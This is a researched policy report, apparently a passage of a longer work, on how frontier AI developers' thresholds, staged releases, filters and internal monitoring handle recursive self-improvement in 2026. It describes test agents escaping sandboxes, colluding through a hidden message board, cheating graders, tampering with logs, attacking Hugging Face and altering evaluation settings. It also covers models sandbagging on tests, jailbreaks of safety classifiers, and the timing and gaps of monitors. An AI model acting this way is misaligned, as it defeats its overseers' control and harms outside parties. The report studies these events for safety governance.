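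OpenAI has kept its wording but plans to revise its Preparedness Framework so that safeguards apply throughout training as well as at release. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for loss of control but none specifically for self-improvement.

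### Where the latest models stand

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, as below High. OpenAI used one set of evaluations to decide whether the models met the High threshold and further assessments as background.

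OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it has released outside the company at the High level. It therefore judged GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to be below High, although it announced its automated research intern the same month. OpenAI's description does not rule out that an internal model had reached High earlier. Since recursive self-improvement depends on internal use, the date when OpenAI's researchers first had such a model would be more informative than the release date.

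In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited OpenAI with admitting the rating instead of avoiding it. He noted that the company had also increased its monitoring and alignment checks, but he did not expect these to be enough if they were ever needed.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended prospectus for its share offering, it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met. In an earlier version of the prospectus, it had warned only that the threshold "may imminently" be met.

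As Zinner points out, the system card and the prospectus can both be true. The system card is about one model, while the prospectus refers to what Anthropic expects from future models and to its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company merely expects. METR's estimate, published five days before the filing, was too uncertain to show whether the pace had doubled, so it would have been unclear whether a rule requiring an observed doubling had been triggered. Acting on expectations gives the company more time to prepare but leaves outsiders with less to check.

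It also leaves unclear which duties now apply. Anthropic's planned safeguards take effect at the threshold. But the detailed rule on outside review applies only if a risk report (the broader assessment Anthropic publishes every three to six months) covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold and the report leaves out important information. On 9 November, Anthropic did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold, and a forecast about later models may not be enough to make outside review compulsory.

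### One company under three frameworks

A hypothetical company shows how differently the frameworks can treat the same facts. Its training compute and algorithmic efficiency have each been tripling every year, so its effective compute has been growing ninefold a year. Then its researchers begin to use much better AI agents, and efficiency starts growing ninefold a year, tripling every six months instead of every year, while compute still grows threefold. People choose every project and decide which results to use, much as they do at real companies. The *Technical primer* published on 30 November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes people as still setting research priorities and judging which ideas to pursue.

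Under Anthropic's policy, this company has probably not crossed the threshold. Its effective compute now grows 27-fold a year, which is only 1.5 times as fast as before, because 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5. Doubling the overall rate of progress would require 81-fold growth. If compute kept growing at the same rate, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold a year to reach the threshold, three times as fast as it originally did. This calculation treats effective compute as a measure of capability, as Anthropic does in its own example, and a benchmark index could give a different answer. The company would also cross the threshold today if it expected to reach the faster rate with its next models.

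OpenAI would probably rate the company's model High, since agents that double the speed of algorithmic progress are likely to be at least as useful as a good mid-career engineer. The model would fall well short of the pace criterion for Critical, which is a fivefold speed-up. It might meet Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold, depending on whether 1.5 times the historical rate counts as "substantially" faster.

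Human control over the projects doesn't affect any of the results based on pace, but it matters a great deal for the thresholds based on full automation, which the company has not met because people still do essential work. Suppose the company then lets AI choose the projects too, and its models can replace all of its research staff, who cost $1 billion a year, for $4 billion. That would meet Anthropic's condition, which allows up to $5 billion, but not Google DeepMind's, because $4 billion is not "comparable" to $1 billion. OpenAI's Critical level doesn't mention cost, so meeting it would depend on whether the AI counted as superhuman.

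Ratings from different developers are hard to compare, because a regulator who read only the ratings might judge the same company dangerous under one framework and ordinary under another. The measurements behind the ratings would be more useful.

### Tests that stop giving an answer

Most capability tests are better at ruling a danger out than at confirming it. A model that can't manage a short, well-defined research task can't run a research programme, but a model that succeeds at the task may still be unable to run one. The problems in RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering, are self-contained and easy to check. Charles Foster of METR told Transformer in 2025 that the test worked as an early warning sign because of the large gap between those problems and real AI research. Models at the time did better than people on RE-Bench for the first two hours and then fell behind.

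Once models pass such a test, the test no longer measures how far they are from the threshold. METR has already had trouble finding tasks long enough for the best models. A low score is also becoming less reassuring, because a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra.

As tests lose their value, developers rely more on the judgement of their own staff, as Anthropic did when it polled 130 researchers. The poll's weaknesses matter more if its results help decide whether a threshold applies. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. OpenAI's High level has a similar problem, because it compares researchers' work with what they did in 2024. People who joined later have no baseline, and those who were there may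 misremember it.

Anthropic argues that fixed tests can miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from a threshold. This lets the company consider all of its evidence, including kinds nobody anticipated when the policy was written. But the requirement is only as strict as whoever judges the argument, whereas a company can be embarrassed if it ignores the result of a test with a published pass mark.

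Waiting for firmer evidence is also risky. OpenAI's pace-based sign of the Critical threshold requires faster progress to last for several months. At five times the 2024 pace, three months would bring as much progress as fifteen months did in 2024, so most of the early stages of an intelligence explosion could pass before OpenAI was sure that one had begun. The other sign, a superhuman AI researcher, might appear earlier. But *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for recognising one, even though AI was already superhuman at some narrow research tasks.

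### Wording that changes as models approach it

A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them, as Anthropic has done several times. Under its first framework, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help was a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic made this ability a "checkpoint" that prompts further evaluation instead, because it had decided that the level it first chose did not warrant those safeguards. It last revised its threshold for AI research in July 2026, four months before announcing that it had met that threshold.

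The July revision made the threshold harder to reach, but Anthropic still treated it as crossed on the basis of a forecast, when it could easily have waited for clearer evidence. The company also publishes each old version with a record of the differences, and it admits that the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revisions are better explained as honest attempts to define a vague threshold than as efforts to avoid crossing it.

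The February change to the consequences of crossing a threshold is more worrying, and someone who follows only the threshold's definition would miss it. Under the original commitment, crossing a threshold without adequate safeguards meant a pause. By the time Anthropic crossed this one, doing so mostly meant carrying out a list of projects and publishing the results.

Companies still need to be able to revise their thresholds, because a framework written in 2025 could not anticipate every danger of 2026, as OpenAI acknowledged after the attack on Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic, too, now thinks policies on releasing dangerous models may also need to cover the speed of development. A fairer arrangement would let a company tighten a threshold at any time but make it wait, or get outside approval, before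 loosening one that its models are close to crossing.

### Developers that judge themselves

In all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the business that would bear the cost. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve the report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April revision, welcomed the tracked levels but found that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

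The break-in at Hugging Face gave critics of OpenAI a concrete example. OpenAI had been treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High for cybersecurity, not Critical. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that if such an attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI "needs to say much more" about how the threshold worked. On 1 September OpenAI gave its first Critical rating in cybersecurity, to Astra. The episode shows that a company has wide latitude to interpret its own thresholds even after a dramatic event, and an acceleration in AI research may not produce such an event.

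Self-improvement has also had less outside testing than other dangers. According to the May critique, the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 names two external evaluators for biology, three for cybersecurity, one for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), and none for self-improvement. Under the critique's proposal, independent bodies would decide when a model has crossed a threshold, and OpenAI would specify in advance what safeguards the Critical threshold would require.

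METR's assessment of Anthropic that autumn was a step in this direction, although Anthropic withheld some of the evidence from readers. Salvaggio (2026) stresses in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report and that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which could have tempted it to exaggerate the power of its research as easily as to play down the risk.

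The developers accept part of this criticism. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally govern all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Until then, it relies on measures such as showing full risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. It calls outside review an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. OpenAI says it intends to involve external organisations as its approach develops. Neither company has given an outsider the power to decide that a threshold has been crossed.

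### Judging the arrangement as well as the model

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, wants to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement that needs stronger guarantees. It announced the project, which has a grant of $875,000, with the Future of Life Institute on 11 August 2026 (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series, Krystal Jackson, IST's director for AI security research, asks which "configurations" call for stronger safeguards.

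Asking about configurations draws attention to how a company uses a model rather than how capable the model is. For example, one company might let a model propose changes to its training code, which engineers test and approve. Another might let the same model change the code, start the training run and judge the result. Both companies would get the same score on a test of the model's abilities, although only the second has removed people from the loop. The invented company above could likewise move from routine development towards full RSI without a new model, by letting its agents choose the projects.

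A rule based on configurations could also be easier to check. An inspector can find out whether a model has permission to start a training run, whereas nobody can directly observe how fast progress would have been without AI. But the inspector can't tell from permissions whether engineers understand the changes they approve.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to turn the distinction into practical risk thresholds and guidance for developers. It also plans to develop ways to monitor systems that can modify their own behaviour and to escalate concerns about them. IST is working with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies, and it says there is broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like". For now, its work can supplement the companies' thresholds but not replace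 them. A developer could start by recording, alongside each model's rating, which research decisions the model may make without human approval.

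## Deciding who gets a new model and with which safeguards

Once a model becomes dangerously capable, its developer has to decide who may use it and which requests it will refuse. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models that they considered too dangerous to offer without safeguards. They reserved the riskiest abilities for small groups of security specialists and used filters to block everyone else's access. This can reduce misuse by outsiders, but it does much less about recursive self-improvement (RSI), which depends on internal use.

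### Five levels of access

| Who gets the model | What this protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the company | Misuse by outsiders, and rivals copying the model through its answers | Customers get no benefit, the company earns nothing from the model, and outsiders can't study it |
| Selected partners | Most misuse, while defenders use the model to fix weaknesses | Everyone else waits, and the company decides who gets protection first |
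| Vetted users | Misuse by anonymous people | Checks take time, and an approved user may still misuse the model |
| Everyone, with filters | Requests that the filters recognise as dangerous | Filters block some harmless work and miss some attacks |
| Everyone, with open weights | Dependence on a few companies | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model |

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can watch for misuse, tighten the filters or close an account. Publishing the weights gives up these powers, but it lets independent researchers examine the model in detail, and people who rely on the model don't have to worry that a company will switch it off.

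Companies often combine these choices, for instance by selling a filtered version to the public and giving vetted users an unfiltered one. None of the five choices restricts how the developer's own staff use the model.

Staged release first attracted wide attention in 2019 with OpenAI's GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only a small version. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. It couldn't withdraw any of these versions, because their weights were public. In 2020, it kept GPT-3's weights private and let customers send requests to the model over the internet, so it could widen or withdraw access as it learned more. OpenAI came to call its general approach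 iterative deployment. The argument for it is that society and developers learn from contact with each model, so a series of modest releases is safer than one enormous release after years of secrecy. This argument is weaker if AI research speeds up, because each new model then either arrives sooner or differs more from the last.

### Giving defenders a head start

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes a post in which Amodei says Anthropic first had a model of what it calls the Mythos class in February 2026. These models are unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. An attacker can use that ability to break into a system, and the system's owner can use it to fix the flaw before an attack, so it matters who gets the model first.

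In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations through Project Glasswing. The partners, which according to ITPro included Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, could use it to secure important software. Large companies are a sensible choice because one repair by Microsoft can protect many computers. But customers are protected only once they install the repair, and a hospital that maintains its own old software gets no help.

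Anthropic didn't offer a model of this class to the public until June. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. He wrote this while defending the company against a critic, and outsiders can check the dates more easily than how much of its lead the company lost. By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The Glasswing partners therefore had about six months before another company offered something comparable.

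### One model under two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had filters for dangerous subjects. Glasswing partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which was the same model without the hacking filters. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version with the hacking filters but without the biology filters.

Fable's filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. The same happens if a classifier detects distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model.

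Anthropic blocks many requests that it thinks are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only material from this safety margin. The margin is especially wide in biology, where Opus 4.8 initially handled most requests. Anthropic had found that Mythos-class models could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised software could. That skill is useful in gene therapy but might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

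The filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but most of the affected users were probably harmless. If attackers were responsible for 200 sessions in every million, and the filters caught all of them while affecting the full 5%, then 49,800 of the 50,000 affected sessions would be harmless.

Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks. They found none, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually, so it also keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread across many requests.

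The arrangement lasted three days before the American government intervened. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government barred foreign nationals from using either model. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including the defenders in Project Glasswing who were using Mythos 5. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved it on 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. A new classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted more harmless coding.

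Anthropic objected that the government had overreacted. Every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* argued instead that Fable would be dangerous if people could easily get past its filters, because Anthropic had judged the unfiltered model too dangerous for the public.

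Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this particular jailbreak gave attackers little. But the newsletter is right that Fable is only as safe as its filters, and the Amazon technique worked on safeguards that testers had already attacked for thousands of hours. Anthropic and its partners have since begun to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. It rates a technique by how much it adds to what weaker tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. A shared scale would make such disputes easier to settle, provided someone other than the developer also does the scoring.

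### Releasing a model rated Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released GPT-6 Astra widely two days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports, for example, that the model built an attack that could run commands on a computer when a well-protected web browser opened a file. The model also found and used two unreported flaws while working on a benchmark of known ones.

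OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model rated Critical once the company judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Members of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defenders, were to get access next. Everyone else got a model trained to refuse such requests more often, with stricter limits for accounts that seemed risky.

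In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other filters behind the model's own refusals. But persistence helps an attacker, which is a good reason to track risky users across conversations, as OpenAI does.

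OpenAI also added monitors that can stop Astra if it starts doing something nobody authorised. They cover all outside use in which the model operates tools, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and require a significant amount of compute. OpenAI warned that they would sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through a company's own software stops.

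OpenAI took less than four weeks from first suspecting that Astra was Critical to releasing it, while Anthropic took about four months from first having a Mythos-class model to offering one publicly. The two periods start at different points, and OpenAI had been strengthening its filters since February, when it released its first model rated High for cybersecurity, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic was more careful.

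### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some launches had already been delayed. The pause is separate from the company's decision to delay training its next generation of models.

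Filters that are good enough for one model may not be enough for its successor. Even if attackers get past both models' filters equally often, the stronger model is riskier because each success gives an attacker more help. A developer has to improve its filters with each generation just to keep the risk from rising, and the pause gives Anthropic time to do so.

Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since Amodei announced several other things at the same time, but it suggests that a developer can hold back a release without immediately losing funding.

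Anthropic can still use a new model itself while general release is paused. Amodei announced a separate 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model for research on future ones. An earlier attempt to use release safeguards against recursive self-improvement applied only to customers.

### Limits on help with AI development

In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed that it had limited Claude's help with building frontier language models because recent models could speed up their own development. Its examples of such work were pretraining systems, software that spreads training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic's launch announcement didn't mention the restriction, but Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to it in *Quoting Jeremy Howard* and an accompanying post.

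Anthropic didn't plan to tell users when it weakened Fable's answers. It would openly send a question about hacking to Opus 4.8, but Fable would still answer a question about pretraining, only less well. To weaken an answer, Anthropic said it might change the user's prompt, alter the model's internal activity as it worked, or use a slightly retrained version. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing the rule this way would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

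Critics objected most strongly to the secrecy. Fortune (2026) reported that they thought a tool should either do what a user asks or openly refuse. Secret limits could also damage research, because a researcher who got poor advice from Fable about an experiment might abandon a good idea without knowing that the limits had weakened the advice. Anthropic's filters make mistakes, so people working outside the restricted areas would also have had reason to doubt the answers they got.

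Anthropic changed the policy the day after the launch. It told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, and that developers who connect their own software to Claude would be given a reason. Willison noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) that the company also apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". He welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the limits altogether, which it did not do.

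The limits probably do little to slow a well-equipped competitor. Anthropic said the limits wouldn't affect the vast majority of coding work, and much of AI research is ordinary coding. Flagged users still get help from Opus 4.8, and agents running that model did all the engineering in the two open-ended research projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made the more basic objection that the limits applied to everyone except Anthropic, which he regarded as having the best model. He argued that a company that wants to slow RSI should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The frontier then couldn't advance "by definition", and the leading company wouldn't gain more power over the rest.

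Howard's rule wouldn't stop frontier progress for long, because rivals a few months behind could use the leader's model to catch up and then build something better. He wasn't recommending a slowdown, since he would rather make RSI open to everyone. But his criticism of Anthropic is sound. If a model is dangerous because it speeds up AI research, the company that built it is best placed to use it that way.

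### Why release comes too late to control RSI

Anthropic's staged release of Mythos Preview gave defenders valuable time, but Anthropic's own researchers were using the model first. The company had a model of this class in February, and by March its researchers were reporting large gains from Mythos Preview. Its security partners got the model in April, and the public got a filtered successor in June.

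Filters can't address the risks of internal AI research either. Fable's classifiers are designed to detect customers who want to attack a computer or make a weapon. A researcher who asks an unfiltered model to improve next year's training code isn't misusing it, but the result could be a model that nobody can control. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

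Withholding a model from customers might even speed up RSI, because the company could do research on the chips that would have served them. OpenAI's records show that compute is easily reassigned. After the company put Astra under stricter security in August, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI was restricting development rather than sales, but a company that postponed a launch could redirect its chips in the same way.

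### What staged release can still do

Release gives outsiders evidence they couldn't get otherwise. Kirgis and colleagues could test how well agents do open-ended research because they had access to Opus 4.8. If developers kept their best models to themselves, governments and independent researchers would have to rely much more on what the companies chose to report. An intelligence explosion could then be well under way before most people had seen any sign of it.

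Use by millions of people also reveals faults that a company's own tests miss. This can help manage RSI because some of the same safeguards protect internal work. OpenAI's monitors for Astra's customers resemble the ones it uses on its own agents, so if a customer's agent evades the monitors, OpenAI can repair both systems. This is more useful when customers and researchers give agents similar work, but customers don't usually ask an agent to train a frontier model.

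A stage before general release can also give governments time to react. In June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Anthropic later promised government testers early access to models that significantly advance the frontier, and to those models' safeguards. The testers might discover an alarming ability while officials can still ask for changes. But the 30 days are counted back from public release, and by then a company may have been using the model for research for months.

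The head start for defenders could also matter for RSI. A future model that escaped its developer's control would be less dangerous if people had already repaired the most important software. Project Glasswing therefore offers some protection against accidents at AI companies as well as against criminals, as long as people can repair new flaws as fast as models can find them.

Limiting access can also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to rivals. A competitor can't train on the answers of a model it can't use, and filters against distillation make such training harder even after release. A leading company that expects to stay ahead for longer can slow down with less risk of being overtaken, but it might use the time to extend its lead instead.

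Amodei's broader argument for releasing frontier models, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that a careful company can change how its competitors behave, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He believes the effect is strongest when the careful company is in the lead. A company that never released anything would find it hard to set an example for release safeguards, and might struggle to attract the people and money it needs to stay at the frontier.

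### How release feeds the loop

The same success pays for more AI research. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share offering, the largest on record. A company with nothing to sell would probably have raised far less. If a company uses such money to double its research compute and nothing else changes, software progress becomes about 1.4 times as fast, according to a rough estimate from Greenblatt's formula. Better filters can indirectly contribute to faster progress by allowing a company to sell a model it would otherwise have to withhold.

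Each release also puts pressure on competitors, who see what is possible, lose customers to the better product and have more reason to automate their own research. Pachocki gave this kind of pressure as OpenAI's reason for pursuing RSI. Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and some of them argue that it has pushed the whole industry closer to RSI.

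Competitors can also learn directly from a released model. Anthropic has identified large-scale attempts to distil Claude, and even customers who follow its rules can use Fable to write ordinary software faster. Releases can therefore strengthen the feedback between companies as well as within them.

How much a release speeds up the field depends on what competitors would have done without it. If they were about to reach the same level anyway, holding the model back would barely slow the field, and the public would lose evidence about the model. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software within about eight months of when Anthropic first had such a model, so abilities do spread quickly. But they might have spread more slowly without Anthropic's releases, which may have encouraged competitors or helped them directly.

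There is much better evidence that staged release reduces misuse than that it can manage RSI. Mythos Preview gave defenders months with a powerful tool, and the imperfect filters on Fable and Astra still made attacks harder. But choosing the first customers carefully did not by itself slow either company's research. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that both were releasing models to selected partners first and pausing some training, "but neither is stopping".

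A developer could make its release process more relevant to RSI by making the main safety decision before researchers use a new model to build its successor. At that point, the company would have to show that the model was well aligned and that monitors could catch it misbehaving. OpenAI did part of this with Astra, which had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.

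## Guarding a model that is used inside the company

An AI company's own staff usually get its strongest model first, so recursive self-improvement (RSI) would happen during internal use, often before the company has finished its safety checks. An agent that helps build the next model also needs access to training code, compute and other models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environments and attacked another company, Hugging Face, over several days. OpenAI has since strengthened its defences a great deal. But it checks for bad intentions mainly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out, and this method is becoming less effective.

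### Why internal use is riskier

A customer who asks an agent to repair a website gives it access to that website. An agent used inside the company that built it may be able to change the code that trains its successor, write the successor's practice tasks or grade the successor's answers. A harmful change to any of these could affect every later model.

The model may also be less safe than the one customers get. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. Staff sometimes weaken a model's safeguards on purpose to find out what it can do. In an August interview that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

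Safety frameworks have mostly focused on release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, researchers could use a model rated High to build its successor before that model had the safeguards required for release.

In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR found that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's permission, but could not have kept it going against serious security measures. That finding is less reassuring now because models have become much better at hacking.

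*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

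Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. The report is weaker evidence than a published test because it doesn't show how often the models misbehaved or how serious the failures were.

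### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. It had reduced their safeguards to see everything they could do, and had put each agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. About 1,200 agents still began communicating through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

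The agents used the board to help each other cheat. Greenblatt (2026), who helped investigate, reports that within four hours they developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had told them to target it. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test calculated scores, not to steal the answers.

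These findings come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt and two METR employees spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They stated that, apart from the redactions they mentioned, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Before they published, people believed that only one or two agents had carried out the attack.

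Amodei compared the agents to a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. The comparison describes their behavior and doesn't imply that they felt loyalty. He also wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

On 19 July, five agents used the work of other agents to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026). Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers only 26 June to 13 July, so it does not examine this break-in.

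The break-in at OpenAI is more relevant to RSI than the attack on Hugging Face, although far fewer agents took part. The agents were trying to do well on a test, not to influence a successor. But graders also determine what reinforcement learning rewards, so an agent that could secretly change a grader might affect what the next model learns. Researchers might also choose a training method based on results an agent had altered.

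OpenAI says Astra, the stronger model it was developing, took no part in exploiting Hugging Face. OpenAI's safeguards therefore failed against weaker agents than those it would soon have to control. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning people get.

The agents left a long written record, which helped the investigators work out what they had done. OpenAI admitted in its technical report that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The failure was therefore partly due to inattention. Better monitoring can correct that, but agents that hid their plans would be harder to stop.

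### How OpenAI responded

Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers if the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could safely restart. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. In mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment. By late October it was resuming frontier training.

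Before the attack, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training run or evaluation in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. It monitors all tool use by Astra.

The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In that hour, 1,200 agents could do 1,200 hours of work. But the agents in July took about four hours to develop their cheat and days to do the rest, so a warning soon after they began to communicate could have prevented most of the damage.

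Stopping a model takes much less time than deciding to stop it. Once staff give the order, a research job stops producing output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A company could act sooner by pausing the model before investigating, but this would interrupt more harmless work.

Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work it covers. A competitor that didn't monitor could run about a fifth more agents on the same chips, so a company has a commercial reason to monitor less than it should.

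In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company would eventually like this documentation to resemble the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power. It accepts that matching their rigor will be hard, because new complexities emerge as AI becomes more capable. Even an imperfect requirement would apply early enough to affect RSI, unlike a review just before release.

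### Isolation and limits on access

OpenAI now trains frontier models in offline environments. According to 日本時事新聞, the training job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The company has also reduced agents' standing permissions and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, so an agent that gets past one barrier should still face another.

To test the new barriers, OpenAI told its strongest models to attack them. The models found ways to escape some isolated environments, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. This test can reveal only weaknesses that today's models are able and willing to find, and a more capable successor may find others.

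Isolation works better for training runs and tests than for automated research. An agent can solve practice problems without the internet, but an agent improving the training code needs to read it, change it and run experiments. The company can still limit how the agent uses this access. For example, it might let the agent test changes on a small model but require a person's approval before a large run.

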